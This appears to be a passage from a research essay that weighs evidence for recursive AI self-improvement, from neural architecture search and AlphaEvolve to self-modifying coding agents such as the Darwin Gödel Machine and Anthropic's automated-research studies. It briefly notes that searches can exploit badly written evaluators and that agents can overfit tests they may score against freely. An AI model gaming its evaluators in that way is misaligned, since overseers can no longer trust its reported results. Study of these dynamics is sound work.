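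Ord considers what happens if one trip around the loop, which he calls the generation time, can't take less than some minimum time. Only a finite number of generations then fit into a year, so progress can't become infinite by a definite date, however large each improvement is. He expects growth to speed up as people leave the loop, then settle into a fast but steady exponential, and eventually level off. That could still be an intelligence explosion, since software would become about 4,000 times as efficient in a year if each generation took a month and doubled its efficiency.

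An agent can change its own scaffold in seconds, without waiting for a new model to be trained, but Ord doubts that such changes would improve it very much. They affect only a small part of what makes a model good at research, so the gains would probably run out unless the model itself also improved. Training a better model takes the same time whether a self-modifying agent or a set of separate services starts the run.

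### Friction

In *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 response to *AI 2027* in Interconnects, the language-model researcher Nathan Lambert argued that progress depends too much on growing computing power to become a self-sustaining loop. He said that AI research also involves looking through data, building intuitions and making lucky finds. In one project, a small dataset meant to teach instruction-following unexpectedly improved a model's mathematics. He also doubted that companies would give automated researchers billions of dollars' worth of scarce computing power.

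By March 2026, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert accepted that models were becoming central to their own development, but he still expected friction to make progress look more linear than exponential. He argued that AI agents can lower a single measure of error, but the best researchers have to make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. He recalled that programs that searched for better architectures and settings caused great excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed his job.

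Lambert also argued that extra agents help less and less. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four of them, but few people can find useful work for thirty or forty, and hardly anyone could think of three hundred tasks a day. AI managers could find the tasks instead, but Lambert expects them to run into the same problem, because similar models tend to propose similar solutions and people will still decide which projects get the computing power.

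His first argument applies mainly to narrow services, since a general agent might learn to balance many measures. His second applies at least as much to agents, because thousands of copies of one model are less varied than a collection of different specialists. Both are reasons to expect a lower λ and some human work that is hard to automate, but the size of these effects has to be measured, and neither argument shows that r is below 1. There is some evidence against the idea that AI will remain unable to exercise judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which one of its models made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models.

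Patel (2026), a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, responds to the complaint about narrow measures in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. Patel says AI research has many measures that are easy to check and informative about general ability, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Improvements found on a narrow task often help with other tasks. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to translate text, and it also proved good at generating images.

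Patel also answers the objection that progress depends on data. He and a Princeton student compared public training datasets and architectures from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better architectures did. But the data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial examples. AI researchers could do both without expertise in any other field. This answers the objection well for pre-training, but less convincingly for the on-the-job skills that Reed has in mind.

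Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly linearly. Those ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so the programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Lambert could therefore be right about the shape of a benchmark curve even if the loop were greatly speeding up research.

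The futurist Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, that each further gain takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to maintain their current pace. His argument covers fully autonomous AI research, so it would still apply if agents replaced services. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

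Naam illustrates the strength of the loop with a model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own rough figures of 9 and 15 percent imply that it needs to be only about 1.7 times as strong. However, they warn that AI affects research as a whole less than it affects the staff, because labour is only part of the cost. If labour accounts for a third of the cost, as one estimate they cite suggests, the 9 percent becomes 3 and the loop has to be five times as strong. With the tenfold estimate of software progress, it would have to be about 2.5 times as strong.

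Naam also sees no sign of runaway acceleration. Since he wrote, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two years. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributes 80 percent of the speed-up to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty, and that Anthropic, which commissioned the study, redacted the most useful evidence. A doubled pace is a considerable acceleration, but it could be a one-time increase. A self-sustaining loop would keep getting faster even if a company stopped adding staff and chips, but the leading companies have been adding both.

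## Experiments with specialised tools and fixed search programs

In 2019 Drexler cited three results from 2017 as early examples of automated AI research. In each case, a program with no general knowledge searched for a better way to build or train neural networks, and people decided what it could search through.

In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues automated part of the design of image-recognition networks. A small network called the controller proposed designs. Another program trained each design, measured its accuracy, and adjusted the controller to make successful choices more likely. The search ran for four days on 500 graphics processors, whereas an earlier search had taken 28 days on 800.

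The controller designed only two small building blocks, making 25 choices for each, such as which operation to apply and how to combine two results. The researchers gave it a menu of 13 operations that were common in published networks, and decided in advance how copies of the blocks would fit together. To save time, they tested the designs on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures, and then used the best blocks in a larger network. This network correctly classified 82.7 percent of the photographs in the much harder ImageNet benchmark. That was 1.2 points better than the best published human design, and it took 28 percent less computation. A human design that was not yet published had also reached 82.7 percent, but it needed almost 1.8 times as much computation as the controller's network.

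*Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used a controller to write formulas for optimisers. One of them, AddSign, compares the direction a weight should move now with the average of its recent directions. In the simplest version, the optimiser doubles the step if the two agree and skips it if they don't. A related formula, PowerSign, multiplies the step by about 2.7 if they agree and 0.37 if they don't. Here too, people chose the ingredients, which included parts of existing optimisers.

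Drexler's other example was population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced. Many copies of a network train at the same time with different hyperparameters. Every so often, the algorithm replaces the weights and hyperparameters of a poorly performing copy with those of a better one, changes the hyperparameters slightly, and continues training. The hyperparameters can therefore improve during a single training run, but people choose which ones may vary and how to score the copies.

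### Random search and the limits of a menu

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested how much of the success of architecture search came from clever search methods. Earlier researchers had compared their methods with random search, but some had tried only one or eight random designs. Li and Talwalkar stopped training poor designs early, which let them try more than 300 with about as much computation as a leading search method used.

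On a standard language benchmark, the best random design had a perplexity of 56.4. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The published figure for ENAS, a leading search method, was 56.3, but the ENAS design scored 58.6 when other researchers retrained it. On CIFAR-10, the design found by random search misclassified 2.85 percent of pictures, compared with 2.89 percent for the ENAS design.

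Another version of random search, in which all the designs shared one set of weights, reached a perplexity of 55.5. That narrowly beat the 55.7 of DARTS, then one of the best search methods. But when Li and Talwalkar repeated their search with different random numbers, they got 56.5, so differences of a few tenths mean little. A hand-designed network with a more elaborate output layer beat all of these with 54.4. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers on architecture search and could not exactly reproduce any of them from the published materials.

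Zoph and colleagues found that their architecture search controller beat random search by more than a percentage point on CIFAR-10 using the same computing power. But they thought random search did well because they had built a good search space. If most designs in the space are good, much of the credit belongs to the people who built it.

The menu is also the main reason these tools didn't start a runaway loop. The 13 operations did not include attention, the central operation of the transformer, so the search could never have found that architecture, which human researchers invented in the same year. Most of the search's results also did little to improve the next search, because a network that is better at recognising photographs is no better at designing networks. A faster optimiser could speed up later searches, since each one trains many candidates, but people still had to decide what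 those searches would look for.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over chip layouts

In 2021 Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described a system, later named AlphaChip, that handles one step of chip design: placing large components, such as blocks of memory, on a chip one at a time. It is scored on how much wiring the layout needs and how crowded the wiring and components are. The system is trained on earlier chips before it starts on a new one. Google reported that it produced layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than those of human experts. The company has used it for several generations of its AI chips, called TPUs.

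Other chip researchers disputed the comparison. In 2023 Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reported that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, an optimisation method from the 1980s, usually did better than Google's method. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had left out the practice on earlier chips, used much less computing power and stopped training too soon. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, argued in 2024 that Google had not published enough for outsiders to check its claims. *Nature*, which had published Google's paper, investigated the complaints and in 2024 added information to the paper but did not retract it.

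Google's use of the layouts is good evidence that they work, but it doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best alternatives. The reply about practice is serious, because a system that learns from earlier chips should do worse without them. But the dispute doesn't matter much for the feedback loop, because even a perfect layout tool would automate only one step in designing a chip, and a new chip takes years to design and manufacture.

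### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, replaces the menu with a language model. Its users don't have to list the permitted changes, because the model can suggest any edit to the code they have opened up for it. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with a fixed order of steps:

1. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is a program that scores each new version.
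2. The search program picks an earlier version from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes an edit.
4. The search program makes the edit and runs the evaluator.
5. It stores the new version with its score and goes back to step 2.

The database keeps a variety of good programs as well as the best ones, which stops the search from settling on one idea too early. The original system used two Gemini models, a fast one that made many suggestions and a more capable one that occasionally made better suggestions. The system runs easy tests on each new program first, then runs harder tests only on the promising ones. A full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines.

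The language models don't choose the problem or change the order of the steps. They can suggest better instructions for their own prompts, which the system also evolves, but their weights stay the same.

Google tried AlphaEvolve on four parts of its own computing systems:

| Task | What the evaluator measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Performance in a simulator, using records of past workloads | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power on average |
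| Dividing up large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training | Running time on real TPUs | Routine 23% faster, Gemini's training time 1% shorter |
| Running the attention operation of a large transformer on GPUs | Running time, with outputs checked against the original code | Attention 32% faster, surrounding code 15% faster |
| Simplifying an arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Chip area and power use, with the circuit's function preserved | Unnecessary bits removed |

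The scheduling result is the best supported. The new rule is a formula a few lines long. Before using it in all its data centres, Google tested it on recent workloads that had not been used in the search. Measurements after the rollout matched the simulator's results. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement of the system, the rule had by then been in use for over a year. Engineers preferred it to a neural network trained for the same job, partly because they could read it and predict what it would do.

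The circuit result is much weaker evidence, because Google's ordinary chip-design software independently found the same simplification at a later stage. Human experts had to confirm that the final version of the attention code was correct for every possible input.

The matrix multiplication result comes closest to a complete feedback loop, because Gemini models suggested changes that made training Gemini more efficient. Novikov and colleagues describe this as Gemini optimising its own training process, though the gains applied to later training runs.

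Making the routine 23 percent faster shortened training by only 1 percent, so the routine must have taken up roughly 5 percent of training time. Speeding it up further, however much, could not have cut total training time by more than that 5 percent or so.

### Results and successors in 2026

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company was regularly using the system to design its next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said one proposed circuit was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the chip. In two days the system also found better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Other changes cut the extra data written by one of Google's databases by 20 percent and the storage that software takes up by nearly 9 percent. The announcement gave no new figure for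 Gemini's training time, so it is hard to tell whether the loop through Gemini had become stronger.

Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes the payments company Klarna, which tried nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks and doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines. This gain is far bigger than Gemini's 1 percent, probably because Google's engineers had already spent years optimising Gemini's training. These are customers' accounts on a page that promotes the product, and customers who gained nothing are unlikely to appear there. Still, the accounts suggest that companies with less optimised code have more to gain.

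Researchers outside Google have built their own versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. It also outperforms two other open-source systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems with the same budget. Many groups can therefore use the basic method without Google's code or its most expensive models.

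Several of these projects work on attention, because every transformer uses it constantly. *Sequence-Aware Split Heuristic to Mitigate SM Underutilization in FlashAttention-3 Low-Head-Count Decoding* (2026) describes a search with OpenEvolve that revealed a weakness in how a widely used attention program divides its work when prompts are short. The researchers let the search change three scheduling settings and kept everything that could affect the model's answers fixed. This made the results easier to trust but ruled out any deeper change to how attention works.

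*AVO* (2026) applies "agentic variation operators" to attention code for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An agent proposes the changes, whereas AlphaEvolve asked a language model for edits. An evolutionary search can therefore contain a general research agent, and the distinction between the two kinds of system is becoming less clear.

### Adding up one percent at a time

If each new improvement cut training time by 1 percent, as AlphaEvolve's did for Gemini, about 69 of them would halve training time and so double efficiency (0.99^69 ≈ 0.5). At one improvement a month, that would take almost six years. To match Forethought's estimate of one doubling every six months, a search program would need to find a new 1 percent saving every two or three days.

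The savings could also speed up the search. If research consisted entirely of training runs, each improvement would shorten the wait for the next one by 1 percent. The first 69 improvements would take 50 months instead of 69, and the next 69 would take 25. But if each improvement is also about 1 percent harder to find than the last, the two effects cancel out and the pace stays constant, as in the growth models when r is 1.

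A company could run hundreds of searches in parallel on different parts of its training code, as long as there were enough slow parts left to improve. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say they take months to help the next version of AlphaEvolve.

The saving in people's time may matter more than the saving in computing power. According to Novikov and colleagues, optimising the Gemini routine took days instead of several months of engineering work. Google put the engineering work at "weeks" in its own announcement, so the size of the gain is uncertain. If the time fell from three months to three days, this task became about thirty times as fast, and the engineers could move on to something else.

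### What general models and people contribute

AlphaEvolve supports Drexler's view that AI can improve AI without rewriting itself or having goals of its own, but it gives less support to his preference for specialists. DeepMind had earlier built a specialised system, AlphaTensor, to find faster ways to multiply matrices. AlphaEvolve did better, although its developers had not designed it for that problem. It improved on the best known method for 14 sizes of matrix, including a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. The previous best, 49, came from a method published in 1969. AlphaTensor had beaten 49 only in binary arithmetic.

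Yet AlphaEvolve did this by using a general model to write a specialised search algorithm, which then found the faster methods. This is close to Drexler's idea of services that develop other services.

It is harder to say whether the model had to be general. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, made new mathematical discoveries with small models trained only on code, and larger models did not improve its results. But FunSearch could change only one short function at a time and needed millions of suggestions from its model, whereas AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines and needs only thousands. When Novikov and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on the matrix problem with only a small model, the results were clearly worse. That small model was also a general one, so the test shows that a more capable model helps but leaves open whether an equally capable specialist would work. As far as anyone has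 shown, though, the strongest search programs now depend on general models.

They also depend on an automatic score. A computer can time a routine thousands of times a day and check that its answers are right, but it can't easily score a proposal for a new kind of training data, whose value may become clear only after an expensive run. Novikov and colleagues name the need for an automated evaluator as AlphaEvolve's main limitation. The system can use a language model to grade qualities such as simplicity, but they had not optimised it for problems that rely on such judgements.

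Writing a good evaluator can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for only after seeing its output. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made its early discoveries, and advised on how to present them. A director of engineering at the software company JetBrains told Google that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

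People therefore still decide what is worth improving and what counts as an improvement. Language models could take over some of this work, since they can already write tests and suggest problems. But a badly written evaluator can give a high score to a program that quickly produces wrong answers, and a search that tries thousands of candidates is quite likely to find such a program.

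## Experiments with self-modifying systems and general research agents

AlphaEvolve improves other programs and leaves its own search program alone. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested a coding agent that works on its own code. They named it after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries each change on a benchmark instead. It also keeps an archive of earlier versions, and repeats these steps:

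1. The search program picks an agent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. A language model reads the logs of that agent's benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The agent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

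Only the scaffold changes, while the language model's weights stay the same. The first agent could run commands and view or replace whole files. After 80 rounds, the best agents could view a few lines at a time and replace a single phrase. They also attempted a problem several times and had a model choose the best attempt.

The share of problems solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages.

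### How much came from self-modification

These gains don't show that self-modification was responsible, because an ordinary search might have found the same improvements. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore ran a version of the experiment in which the first agent made every change. The agents it produced could get better at programming, but none of them wrote the next agent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
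|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Full system, but always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system without the archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent made every change, the search still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. Roughly three fifths of the improvement therefore didn't depend on improved agents making the changes, though the rest apparently did. The restricted version made most of its progress early and then slowed down. Only 33 percent of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 51 percent in the full system.

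Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the fixed modifier's score of 28 percent is unlikely to be due to chance. But the fixed modifier has only one reported score on each benchmark, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

Removing the archive hurt performance much more than holding the modifier fixed. People designed the archive and the rules for choosing from it, and the system couldn't change either. The most valuable part of this self-modifying system was therefore a fixed search program, much like AlphaEvolve's.

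The comparison tests whether it helps to have the improved agents make later improvements. This is slightly different from self-modification in the classic sense, because each new agent is an edited copy and its parent stays in the archive unchanged. A laboratory with a separate code-improvement service could get the same benefit by replacing that service with the best agent it had found. The experiment is good evidence that upgrading the improver helps, which Drexler and his critics both expect, but it doesn't show that the improver has to upgrade itself.

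### Making the improvement process editable

Several groups have extended the design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search using the performance of whole lineages of agents. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem.

The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a fixed procedure for turning failed attempts into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too. They ran each version five times and reported the median. The editable procedure made little difference in programming, where the new system improved from 8.4 to 26.7 percent on the full Polyglot benchmark, a gain comparable to the original's.

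They then tried two other tasks: predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and writing reward functions to train simulated robots. The full system scored 0.710 on papers and 0.372 on robots, compared with 0.0 and 0.213 when the original improver made every change. The difference in ability is smaller than these scores suggest, because the first agent scored zero on papers by answering in the wrong format. When people rewrote the older system's fixed procedure for each task, it scored 0.590 and 0.348, close enough to the full system's scores that the difference could be due to chance. An editable improvement process may therefore save people the work of adapting it to each field, but it hasn't clearly outperformed one adapted by hand.

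The best result came from moving the improvers to a new field, grading solutions to math olympiad problems. Over 50 rounds, the original improver typically made no progress. The improvers from the paper and robot runs raised the score by 0.620, even when they started with the original grading agent. These improvers had added records of past scores and notes on what had worked, which are useful in any field. In this experiment, the system had become better at improving agents as well as at the tasks.

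But the advantage didn't last when Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the improvers keep changing for 200 rounds. The runs with a transferred agent reached 0.640 and the runs from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. They say their experiments don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### An ignition test

Programming and grading are only indirectly related to AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system for improving an agent that does research tasks, such as training a model to reach a higher score. An outer agent rewrites the research agent's scaffold, and an inner loop tests each rewrite on research tasks with a fixed budget, so a better score means that the agent does more with the same money.

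In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven of them. The research agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that the company's staff had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat the staff's agent on four other benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which had played no part in the search. Many of the changes were practical. For example, the original agent reread its entire history at every step, while the final one read a short summary, which made its prompts about fifty times shorter on some benchmarks.

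The staff's own agent did the rewriting throughout the eight days and never changed, although Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement. The run therefore resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison run with a fixed modifier. It shows that one agent can greatly improve another, as a development service does in Drexler's model.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether the process could be recursive by giving the rewriting job to an agent that the system had discovered about halfway through. They call this an ignition test, because progress can accelerate only if the improved agents are also better at making improvements. After 50 steps, three runs with the discovered agent averaged 0.780, and three with the staff's agent averaged 0.782. The runs with the discovered agent got close to their final score in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the researchers consider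 three runs too few to tell whether it was really faster. An agent can evidently become much better at research tasks without becoming measurably better at improving research agents.

### What frozen weights leave out

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue that rewriting a scaffold can extend what a frozen model can do. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, which lets it check repairs it couldn't check before. However, they assume that every model has a ceiling that no scaffold can raise. If an agent scores 20 and its model's ceiling is 70, its future gains can't total more than 50 points, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. Getting past the ceiling requires new weights or a new architecture.

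A ceiling on what scaffolding can add to a fixed model is plausible, but nobody knows how high it is for any given model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment that would add abilities to a scaffold one at a time, keep the model fixed, and count how many problems the agent can ever solve. Benchmark curves can't replace this experiment, because any score capped at 100 percent has to level off, even if the underlying ability keeps growing.

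The Darwin Gödel Machine's results show that the relative importance of model and scaffold varies a lot. On the Polyglot benchmark, its agents used OpenAI's o3-mini, and 80 rounds of rewriting their scaffold raised their score to 30.7 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.0 percent in the original scaffold, so changing the model would have achieved slightly more than all 80 rounds. On SWE-bench, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 19.0 percent in the original scaffold but 59.5 percent in the improved one.

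The time and compute needed to train a model are another reason for caution in applying these results to a system that retrains itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a new agent about every four hours, and nearly half of its agents couldn't edit code. AIDE² rejected 92 of its 99 rewrites. This many failures is practical when each attempt is a new scaffold, but not when each is a frontier model that takes weeks or months to train. A system that retrained itself would have to rely on well-chosen small trial runs. However, it could also raise the limit on its own abilities, so experiments with frozen weights may underestimate how far it could improve.

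A company could test how much recursion contributes when models train their successors by giving half its research projects to the newest model and half to last year's, then comparing the resulting models. This would be equivalent to holding the modifier fixed, and neither half would require a model to edit itself.

### General agents on open research problems

None of this shows whether the systems doing the research must be general or choose their own steps. Many researchers expect the ability to do AI research to develop from general coding models. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere, 17 of whom described roughly this progression. Three studies that Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* test how far its general models have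 progressed.

The first is about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with a weaker one as its only teacher. It is a proxy for the problem of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the strong model would be right 80 percent of the time if trained on correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 70 percent has recovered half of the gap.

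In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then recovered 97 percent in five days. They came up with their own ideas, trained models, analysed the results and shared their findings on a forum. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

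The comparison is somewhat unfair to the researchers. Two people working ten hours a day would have put in 140 hours, and the agents started with the researchers' code. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which makes it easier to find a method that suits one test. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another failed on programming. Wen and colleagues tried a third method, which had recovered 78 percent of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It gained half a point, which was within the measurement noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly. Even so, the 97 percent result comes from small models and one kind of data, and it doesn't show that the agents can improve the models Anthropic sells.

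Wen and colleagues also found evidence that autonomy helps. In early tests, telling the agents which steps to follow often made the results worse, though there are no published figures for this. The agents still needed some direction, and did much better when people gave each one a different starting idea. Without this, they soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the model learn from its own answers.

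Lambert expected this problem with large numbers of similar agents. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also found it in programming, where they ran 30 agents from one family of models on 55 problems and most of the agents failed on the same 23. A fixed program that gives the agents different starting points could recover some of the performance lost to these shared failures.

The second study uses a test that Anthropic repeats for every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

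This is strong evidence that models have improved at a well-defined task. It doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast, as the company itself warns, because the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was. The test is also weak evidence about whether the work requires a general agent, because the goal and scoring method are fixed, and a search program such as AlphaEvolve can handle that kind of problem.

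The third study comes closer to measuring research taste. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had chosen an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked each one what to do next. Another model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and those from Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

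Cunningham and colleagues cite this comparison. It shows improvement from one model to the next, but not that Mythos Preview makes better decisions than Anthropic's researchers, because it used only moments where the researcher had chosen badly. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. If researchers choose well nine times out of ten, the suggestions of a model with these success rates would be better about 24 percent of the time. Such a model could be very useful for second opinions long before it was ready to make the decisions itself.

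### Research taste as a separate service

Anthropic's agents both devised experiments and wrote the code for them, but the benchmark *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates these tasks. The model under test reads about a research problem and describes an experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The first model reads the report but never sees the code, then decides what to try next. It continues until it has used 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

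They also recruited 24 human experts, who designed experiments for the same coding agent without AI help. The best human attempt at each of the eight tasks was the standard. The main measure is how much computing a model needs to match the expert's result. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

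This efficiency in reaching an expert's result has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If it carried over to frontier research, a company short of chips would get more out of each experiment, which would matter a great deal for the growth models. The quality of the final results relative to the experts' has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

The split is some of the best evidence for Drexler's view. Ngo doubted that one service could understand a complicated problem and pass that understanding to another. In TasteVal, a model does this with ordinary written instructions and designs experiments well enough to beat the experts, so at least this part of research taste can work as a service.

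However, a general model provides the service, and there are signs that its breadth matters. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. In the less efficient runs, most submissions followed a known recipe and adjusted its settings, which a narrow search program might also do. In runs at least half as efficient as the experts', most submissions combined several published ideas in a new way, which requires knowing the literature and judging which ideas fit together. None of the models' submissions contained an important part that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts'.

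TasteVal also doesn't test the hardest decisions, because people chose the problems and provided quick, reliable scores. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to work out how to measure progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts had known the scoring method, so the lower figure may also understate the model's relative efficiency.

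Anthropic's similarly named TASTE benchmark comes closer to testing how well a model chooses problems. The model must predict which proposal experienced researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77 percent of the time. That is well above guessing but low enough to show how hard it is to specify good taste, let alone train a narrow service to provide it. Agreement with experts also doesn't show that the preferred project would have succeeded.

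### One agent or a team

Jaffe and Sherburn made one direct comparison between a divided system and a unified one. They had Claude Opus 4.8 do the same eight tasks first as the designer working through the separate coding agent, and then as a single agent that did everything. Both setups had the same amount of GPU time. The divided system was 0.84 times as efficient as the experts and the single agent was 0.80 times as efficient, which is not a meaningful difference.

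Dividing the work between a designer and a coder cost about $190 per attempt, compared with $101 for the single agent, partly because extra models checked the messages between the two. But the single agent, which carried out about three times as many training runs, scored its work half as often and was slightly more likely to mistake random variation for progress.

This is good evidence against the idea that AI research needs unity, at least for projects of this size. But both halves of the divided system were the same general model, so it doesn't show that specialists can do the work. Nobody seems to have published an equal-cost comparison of a general research agent and a team of truly specialised components on AI research.

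Such an experiment would need several comparisons, because each of the disputed properties requires its own.

| Comparison | Property it tests |
|---|---|
| One general agent against copies of the same model in fixed roles | Unity |
| General models in fixed roles against specialists in the same roles | Generality |
| A team that plans its own work against one that follows a fixed order of steps | Autonomy |
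| A researcher that edits its own scaffold against one that a separate service upgrades equally often | Self-modification |

The specialists might include a program that filters data, one that searches for architectures, and a model that chooses the next experiment and is trained only on records of past ones. The tasks should include some with no ready-made score and some where the stated problem is misleading, such as a request for a better optimiser when the fault is in the data. Critics of the services view expect specialists to do worst on these two kinds of task.

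Every team should have the same total budget, and that budget should cover the cost of developing the specialists. The comparison would unfairly favor the specialists if it left out months of their training, or if it counted the general model's entire training cost against a few research projects. It would be fairest to report the results for different numbers of projects.

The teams should also work for several rounds, with each team using the improved AI from one round to do the next, because a single round would show which team does better research but not whose progress speeds up. This would be expensive, since even one round would need many tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn used eight, which was too few to detect a 25 percent difference between the divided system and the single agent. Detecting a difference of that size would take at least 32 tasks in a single round.

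If the specialists kept up over several rounds, including on the misleading problems, that would seriously weaken Ngo's case for a general system. If they fell behind while the general models in fixed roles kept up, the loop would need general models but not a single unified agent. Success for the specialists could still be ambiguous, because the cheapest way to build them today would probably be to train them on a general model's output. The loop could then run without general systems, but a general system would have helped to build it.

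## How AI companies automate their own research

AI companies' internal practices show which systems they choose to speed up research, although this isn't a controlled comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most about their practices. Both rely mainly on general-purpose models that write code and run experiments for staff.

### More code, and perhaps more research

Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By May 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that staff merged (accepted into the shared codebase). In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

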